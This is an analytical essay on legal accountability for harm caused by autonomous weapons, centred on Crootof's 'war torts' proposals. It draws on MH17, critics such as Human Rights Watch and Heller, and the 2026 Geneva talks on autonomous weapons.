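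The fullest version of the proposal is a broad treaty on autonomous weapons with more detailed protocols. One protocol would cover liability and require member states to let victims sue in domestic courts, which may mean giving up their usual immunity. The treaty might also create a special tribunal, which states might accept more readily than a general court because it could hear only one kind of case. Since victims rarely have the money to sue a state, and their own governments may have diplomatic reasons not to, independent officials called "International Representative Plaintiffs" could sue for them. A single country could also pass its own law, but Crootof expects that to cause diplomatic conflict.

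Crootof argues that states have an incentive to agree to a law of war torts because the public will demand that someone answer for the first disaster. Without such a law, courts would probably stretch criminal law to find a culprit. This threat would persuade a government only if it expected foreign or international courts to gain custody of its officers.

### Flight MH17, with and without a crew

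On July 17, 2014, a surface-to-air missile brought down MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Suppose a state's own soldiers operated the launcher. If they knew the aircraft was a passenger jet, they committed a war crime. If they suspected it and fired anyway, they were reckless, which is usually enough for a war crime. A superior who knew what they were about to do and failed to stop them could also be guilty. But if the crew made reasonable checks and honestly mistook the jet for a military transport, no one is guilty under international criminal law, even though people fired the missile. The accountability gap therefore predates autonomous weapons, which widen it by removing the person whose state of mind a court would examine.

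Now suppose the launcher was autonomous. A commander switched it on to attack military aircraft, and it misclassified the airliner and fired. The commander was reckless if earlier tests had shown that the system confused airliners with military aircraft and the commander still used it under a busy air route. If the system had performed well in testing and the commander had no warning, nobody acted willfully. Command responsibility doesn't apply either, because there was no crime to prevent or punish. That leaves only state responsibility, which applies if the attack broke international humanitarian law and the launcher's actions are attributable to a state.

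The real case has tested both kinds of liability. In 2022 a Dutch court sentenced three men, two of them Russian, to life in prison, but The Moscow Times (2025) reports that Russia refuses to extradite its citizens. The court acquitted a third Russian, according to UN News' *UN aviation council finds Russia responsible for downing of Malaysian Airlines flight* (2025). The convictions were for murder, so they do not show how a war crimes court would have judged the same facts.

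In March 2022, Australia and the Netherlands also brought a case against the Russian state before the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. The case concerned Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, which requires states to "refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight". In May 2025 the Council found the claims "well founded in fact and in law". According to ICAO, this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between member states. The European Court of Human Rights also found Russia responsible in 2025, according to the Dutch government's *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026).

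The two governments had also asked the Council to order Russia to negotiate over reparations. The Council issued its formal decision on June 30, 2025, and Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on September 18, according to the American Society of International Law. Russia argues that the Chicago Convention does not apply in armed conflict. In November 2026, Russian Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said the Council's decision was "frozen" and the appeal had reached the merits, according to the state news agency Prime (2026). By then the Netherlands had spent more than €220 million on the disaster, and Russia was still delaying the compensation proceedings, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch government's MH17 costs rise to €220 million* (2026).

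These cases support Crootof on the law. Two international bodies held a state responsible, and Article 3 bis, as ICAO quotes it, does not mention intent, so the duty it sets out could plausibly cover an autonomous launcher. But the Council applied an aviation treaty, which would not cover people killed on a cruise ship or in a village, and the Court applied a human rights convention.

The record on payment is much worse for the proposal. It took almost 11 years to get a ruling from the Council, and Russia, which it ruled against, is contesting both the law and the facts. Crootof hoped that states would pay more readily if payment carried less blame. That fits the United States, which offered compensation within days of shooting down Iran Air 655. But Russia accuses the investigators of bias and of ignoring Ukraine's role, and a milder name for the wrong is unlikely to change that.

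### The case for personal accountability

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, finds the same gap in criminal law but, unlike Crootof, argues that states should ban a weapon if nobody can be punished for what it does. Human Rights Watch accepts that assigning responsibility to the state would be relatively easy. But it wants individuals, or at least companies, to be held responsible, because punishment deters future crimes and shows victims that the law condemns what happened to them. International law also requires states to prosecute war crimes.

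"War Torts" also finds civil lawsuits inadequate. Its main example is the United States, where the law is unusually favorable to people who sue. The US military is immune from claims over its policy choices, its combat activities and events in foreign countries. Contractors that build a weapon to the government's specifications are usually immune too. Families of the Iran Air victims sued the United States and lost because of the immunity for combat activities. Even without immunity, a family would struggle to prove that a weapon's software was defective, because the weapon might kill civilians while working as designed.

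Human Rights Watch also considered compensating victims without requiring proof of fault, as governments do for vaccine injuries. It doubted that many governments would agree or that autonomous weapons were valuable enough to justify such a scheme. Its deeper objection, which it also applied to strict liability, was that compensation is not accountability because it does not express blame.

Crootof agrees in *War Torts* that convicting someone for an accident that nobody willed would be wrong, but denies that this makes the weapon unlawful. A weapon's legality has never depended on whether a court could convict an individual each time it caused a violation. To solve the immunity problem, Crootof proposes that states waive their immunity by treaty. The proposal is coherent, but it requires states to consent, and Human Rights Watch doubts they would.

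### Punishment and deterrence

State liability does not meet the demand for punishment, because a state cannot be imprisoned and taxpayers provide the money. Crootof would say that nobody deserves criminal punishment in the hard case, which is a good answer if the commander was careful but a weaker one if not. Either way, it does little for families who want someone to admit that their relatives were wronged. An apology could help, and the law of state responsibility provides for one. Yet Crootof expects states to cooperate because a war tort carries less blame, and a large part of what Human Rights Watch wants for victims is to have someone blamed for the harm.

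Crootof has the stronger position on deterrence, at least in theory. The threat of prison cannot make a commander prevent an accident that the commander could not foresee. A defense ministry can do more, since it decides which weapons to buy, how long to test them and where to use them. Liability would put the cost on the institution that makes those choices. Human Rights Watch warns that a weapon could commit repeated violations before any commander had enough warning to be liable, but strict liability would apply from the first accident.

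The deterrent effect would depend on the size of the payment and the chance of having to make it. The $32 million that the United States paid in Afghanistan and Iraq was trivial beside the cost of the two wars. If compensation stayed at that level, a government could treat it as a fee for continuing as before, and Crootof acknowledges that tort liability can look like a license to cause harm for a price. Human Rights Watch cites research linking more certain consequences to fewer offenses, but the consequences for Russia over MH17 have been far from certain.

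Attempts to hold individuals accountable in that case have not been much more successful. The Dutch court cannot reach the two convicted Russians, and President Vladimir Putin has immunity there for as long as he is head of state, as Radio Svoboda reported in July 2026. A ban would also have an enforcement problem. If a state broke it and the weapon killed civilians by accident, their families would still need compensation, and the state would be the obvious party to pay.

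States could also use payment to avoid investigating whether anyone was reckless. After shooting down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States compensated the victims' families, and the Navy never publicly punished anyone. Crootof's proposal leaves prosecutors free to act, and states already have a duty to investigate suspected war crimes. But a government that can settle a case by paying has less reason to investigate its own officers, so a war torts treaty would need to require an investigation as well as payment.

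## From 2022 to 2026: lawful harm, critics and treaty talks

Under Crootof's 2016 proposal, many civilians who lose relatives in war would still receive nothing, because a war tort required a violation and the law permits some attacks that kill civilians. Crootof's 2022 article in the *New York University Law Review*, also titled *War Torts*, deals with those lawful deaths and describes the accountability gap for them as "built-in". Existing law offers prosecution or reparation only after a violation, so nobody is liable for harm that is lawful and unintended, however many people it hurts.

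In 2016, Crootof's case for a new kind of liability rested on autonomous weapons. Her later claim does not depend on the kind of weapon, because a bomb from a piloted aircraft leaves the same accountability gap as an autonomous drone. The University of Richmond School of Law lists a talk she gave at Yale in February 2023, "War Torts: Addressing the Actual IHL Accountability Gap" (IHL is international humanitarian law). The word "actual" in the title marks this change.

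### What states would pay for

The 2022 proposal would require states to compensate civilians for harm in armed conflict, whether or not the act that caused it was lawful. Haim Abraham, in *Frameworks for Accountability*, a 2023 article on tort law and war, sets out Crootof's reasons for holding the state liable rather than the individual soldier. A state has the money, can spread the cost and is well placed to prevent the harm. Claimants also don't have to work out which person in a long chain made the mistake.

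Suppose an army learns that its enemy stores rockets in a warehouse. Its officers check the target, expect the blast may kill one or two people nearby, reasonably judge that destroying the rockets justifies the risk, and attack at night. The blast kills four members of a family next door. The officers have not broken international humanitarian law, even though more people died than they expected.

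Under the 2016 proposal, the state owes the family's surviving relatives nothing because the strike was lawful, even if an autonomous weapon carried it out. Under the 2022 proposal in its ideal form, the state compensates the relatives whether a pilot or an autonomous weapon selected the point of impact.

Suppose an autonomous weapon misses the warehouse and destroys a crowded clinic, and a tribunal finds a serious violation even though every officer was careful. Both versions would make the state pay, but under the 2022 version the victims would not have to argue over whether the attack was lawful.

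Whether a state would have to pay for the lawful strike depends on the standard of liability, which Crootof has not chosen. According to Abraham, the 2022 article compares strict liability, which favors claimants, with a standard of reasonable care, which favors states. The officers in the warehouse case probably took reasonable care, so the relatives would again get nothing under that standard. A system meant to cover lawful harm needs strict liability, or something close to it, to help the people existing law leaves out.

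In 2022, Crootof also left open who would hear claims, who could bring them and what evidence claimants would need. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof 2023) examines possible forums: international tribunals, claims commissions, victims' funds, domestic courts and hybrids. A permanent system would differ from the bodies that states set up after particular crises, such as the proposed International Claims Commission for Ukraine. Crootof thinks those bodies help "specific and politically popular populations" but have too narrow a reach.

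Whether victims receive any money could depend on who can bring the claim. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for wrongful harm to people, property and the environment during an armed conflict. The Court treated individual victims as the ultimate beneficiaries, but they had no right to sue or to receive payment directly. The Court did not explain how it reached the total, and one judge described sums of this kind as "snatched from thin air". Abraham argues that Crootof's system would protect civilians better if they could sue, since their own governments may have political reasons not to. Yet Abraham thinks only states should hold the right to reparation.

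### Cost, incentives and states that refuse

Paying for lawful harm would cost governments more than paying only for violations. Crootof's point about spreading costs is a partial answer to this objection. The family next to the warehouse already bears a loss from the war, and compensation would shift some of it to taxpayers, who can each bear a small share. This is a good argument about fairness, but it won't reassure a finance ministry that cannot predict how much it would have to pay.

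The effect on incentives is harder to judge. If a state owes the same amount for a lawful death as for an unlawful one, obeying the law saves it no compensation. The threat of prosecution would still be a reason to obey, because Crootof wants war torts to supplement war crimes, not replace them. An enemy might also store more rockets beside homes to increase the compensation the other side owes. But a state that pays only for violations has a reason to insist that every strike was lawful and to avoid learning who died. Requiring it to pay for lawful deaths too would weaken that reason.

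Abraham reports that Crootof doubts that liability would directly make states more careful. Crootof expects indirect pressure instead, and hopes that claims would produce better information about civilian harm. This modest claim is more believable than a prediction that armies would hold their fire to save money.

States that fight often would pay the most, so they would have the least reason to join. A country could instead start a national program without a treaty, though it could also cut or end the payments. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* proposes such a program, based on an American scheme from the Second World War that still requires employers or the government to compensate civilian contractors for deaths and injuries from war hazards. Under the proposal, states would offer similar compensation to any civilian harmed by their military operations. *Tort Liability in Warfare*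 (2024) favors letting civilians sue and argues that the usual policy reasons for states' near-total immunity are inadequate. Going to court would make victims less dependent on the government that harmed them, though a family in a war zone would still need a lawyer and evidence.

### Compensation for something that was not wrong

Abraham also objects to Crootof's comparison with domestic law. Crootof notes that people may lawfully own a dog, build a reservoir or put on a fireworks show, and may still have to pay if someone gets hurt. Abraham replies that people in peacetime may not injure one another without consent or authority, whereas in war the law authorizes some injuries and injuring people is partly the aim. If states owed reparation for lawful attacks, Abraham argues, the law would treat the same deaths as both permissible collateral damage and wrongs.

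The contradiction disappears if payment does not imply that anyone did wrong. An employer can pay workers' compensation for an accident without a finding of fault. Crootof suggests having both an adversarial system based on fault and an administrative one without it, a conclusion Abraham calls "apt". The relatives in the warehouse case would use the administrative system, which would give them money without blaming anyone. Human Rights Watch considered that inadequate even for unlawful killings. The name "war torts" also fits a no-fault system badly, since a tort is a civil wrong.

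### Machine errors and human errors

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller calls the accountability problem "significantly overstated". Heller, a professor at the University of Copenhagen and an adviser on war crimes to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and stays calm, while real soldiers are biased, frightened and tired. He expects autonomous weapons eventually to comply with international humanitarian law better than people ever have.

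On accountability, Heller starts with a soldier who attacks a vehicle that he genuinely believes is an enemy tank. If the vehicle turns out to be civilian, the soldier has not committed a war crime. If an autonomous weapon makes the same mistake, nobody is guilty of a war crime either. Autonomous weapons therefore make accountability worse only if they leave a larger gap than human soldiers already do, and Heller expects them to misidentify fewer targets.

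That last step depends on the number of attacks as well as the error rate. In an invented example, soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks and hit the wrong target in 5% of them, making 50 mistakes. Machines with a 2% error rate would make only 20 mistakes in 1,000 attacks, but 60 if the army used them for 3,000. A government that risks fewer of its own people may well attack more often.

Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that fewer casualties will make it easier for democracies to go to war, a concern close to the subject of Crootof's 2015 article. Heller even thinks critics understate this danger, since sparing foreign civilians could also make a government more willing to fight. But most weapons of the past century had the same effect, so Heller sees this mainly as an objection to modern warfare.

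Marta Bo replied in May 2025, in a symposium on Heller's article, that the comparison between human and machine errors does not work. Without statistics on how often soldiers hit the wrong target, there is no human error rate to compare with the machine's. States have not agreed on what error rate is acceptable, and a weapon's accuracy on test data may not hold on a new battlefield.

Bo also argues that people and machines increasingly choose targets together. Programmers and the workers who label training data influence what a system recognizes, and its output then influences commanders. Bo cites a report by the magazine *+972* on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as possible targets in Gaza. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to check that the person was male. If the system has marked the wrong man, the person who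 approved the strike has also made an error.

Bo accepts that a gap already exists, and quotes Crootof's description of it as "built-in", but denies that it is inevitable. An army can call something a mistake to hide failures in how it selects targets. Bo wants to rethink criminal responsibility so that it fits harm with many causes, and warns against simply blaming the nearest person. In some aviation cases, pilots still took the blame for accidents even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

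Heller is right that a family's loss is the same whether a soldier or a machine made the honest mistake. This weakens the case for the 2016 proposal's stricter rule for autonomous weapons and strengthens the case for the 2022 proposal, which covers both kinds of mistake. Bo's example also supports the 2022 proposal. A person approved the strikes that Lavender suggested, so a rule limited to autonomous weapons would not cover them.

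### Changing the criminal law

States could also amend international criminal law, since they wrote it. McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability: Putting the Cart before the Horse*, argues that the accountability gap is therefore a poor guide to whether states should ban the weapons. She argues that they should first decide which weapons are acceptable and then, if they want individuals to be liable for particular accidents, define crimes that cover those accidents.

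The existing crimes are narrow. McDougall cites an International Criminal Court judgment that interpreted knowledge of a consequence as "virtual certainty" that it would occur. A court could still convict an official who kept a weapon in use after learning that a programming error made it attack indiscriminately.

A supporter of a ban could reply that states may never make the amendment, or may take decades to do so, while the weapons are already in use. China, Russia and the United States do not belong to the International Criminal Court, so a change to its treaty might not apply to their forces. The obvious amendment would also punish negligence, a step Crootof opposed in 2016. These are good reasons to doubt that criminal law will close the gap soon, and could support a temporary halt. They don't show that the weapons are unacceptable in themselves, so McDougall's main point still holds.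 A permanent ban needs another justification, such as evidence that the weapons cannot distinguish civilians from fighters.

McDougall sees no special difficulty with state responsibility, the basis of Crootof's 2016 proposal, because it does not depend on intent.

### Inquiries inside the armed forces

Armed forces can respond to an accident without waiting for a court or a treaty. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls such responses "administrative accountability". They include internal inquiries, noncriminal penalties and organizational changes. Investigators do not have to prove that anyone intended a crime, so they can deal with carelessness and accidents that were nobody's fault.

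In the earlier example of an autonomous launcher that shoots down an airliner, an inquiry could withdraw the model from service, order new tests and discipline an officer who ignored a safety procedure. A criminal court would decide whether the defendants were guilty and might acquit them all. Dickinson also argues that regular investigations create a group of officials who take the rules seriously and encourage others in government to follow them.

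Dickinson acknowledges that internal inquiries depend on officials being willing to pursue their own colleagues. The Navy publicly punished no one over Iran Air 655, which gives victims little reason for confidence. An inquiry may also leave victims without compensation or even an explanation. Still, Dickinson points out that in some cases it may be the only accountability available in practice.

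Inquiries and compensation would work better together. A ministry that has to pay for accidents has a financial reason to find their causes, and the findings could give victims the evidence they lack. But the state would have to share those findings, and it might investigate less thoroughly if it expected claimants to use them.

### The Geneva talks

States have debated autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few governments can block a decision. According to McDougall, its expert group agreed in 2018 that people must always answer under "applicable international law" for decisions to use force. The group also agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines. The phrase "applicable international law" refers to existing law, so the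 agreement creates no new liability.

The expert group met again at the end of August 2026. Thibodeau thought the session could be pivotal (*Expert Backgrounder*, 2026). On September 4 the group adopted a report on its work since 2024, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). AFP reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, and described it as a first step toward talks on a possible treaty (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

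States then met for the Convention's review conference from November 16 to 20. According to *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026), published beforehand, they were due to consider what could form the basis of a future agreement. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Only 14 governments had called for a ban in 2016, but the two figures are not directly comparable because a binding agreement could regulate the weapons without banning them all.

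The conference ended with only a minimal consensus. The Convention's 128 parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding agreement, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

The expert group's report is not a treaty, so it cannot oblige a state to compensate victims or create a new crime. The rules on compensation and war crimes still come from older law. Reisman, in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, quotes the Hague Convention of 1907, under which a warring party that violates the convention's regulations must, "if the case demands, be liable to pay compensation". Additional Protocol I, added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, contains a similar rule. Individuals remain liable for war crimes if they had the required state of mind. The relatives of the family beside the warehouse would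 not receive compensation under any of these rules.

In *The Misguided Effort to Regulate Military AI*, Dear and Pacholska argue that states need no new rules because existing law applies whatever the technology and holds humans accountable when they delegate force to machines. This is a reasonable position on the state's duty to pay for violations, since the Hague rule does not depend on the weapon. But it does not help victims find a court or answer Crootof's objection to the harm that existing law permits.

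The failure in Geneva is a bigger setback for the 2016 proposal than for the 2022 one. In 2016 Crootof hoped to attach liability rules to a treaty on autonomous weapons, and negotiations on such a treaty still have no mandate. The 2022 proposal covers every weapon, so it could begin with a claims commission or a national program. But it would also require more of governments, which would have to pay for harm from lawful strikes by aircraft they already fly.
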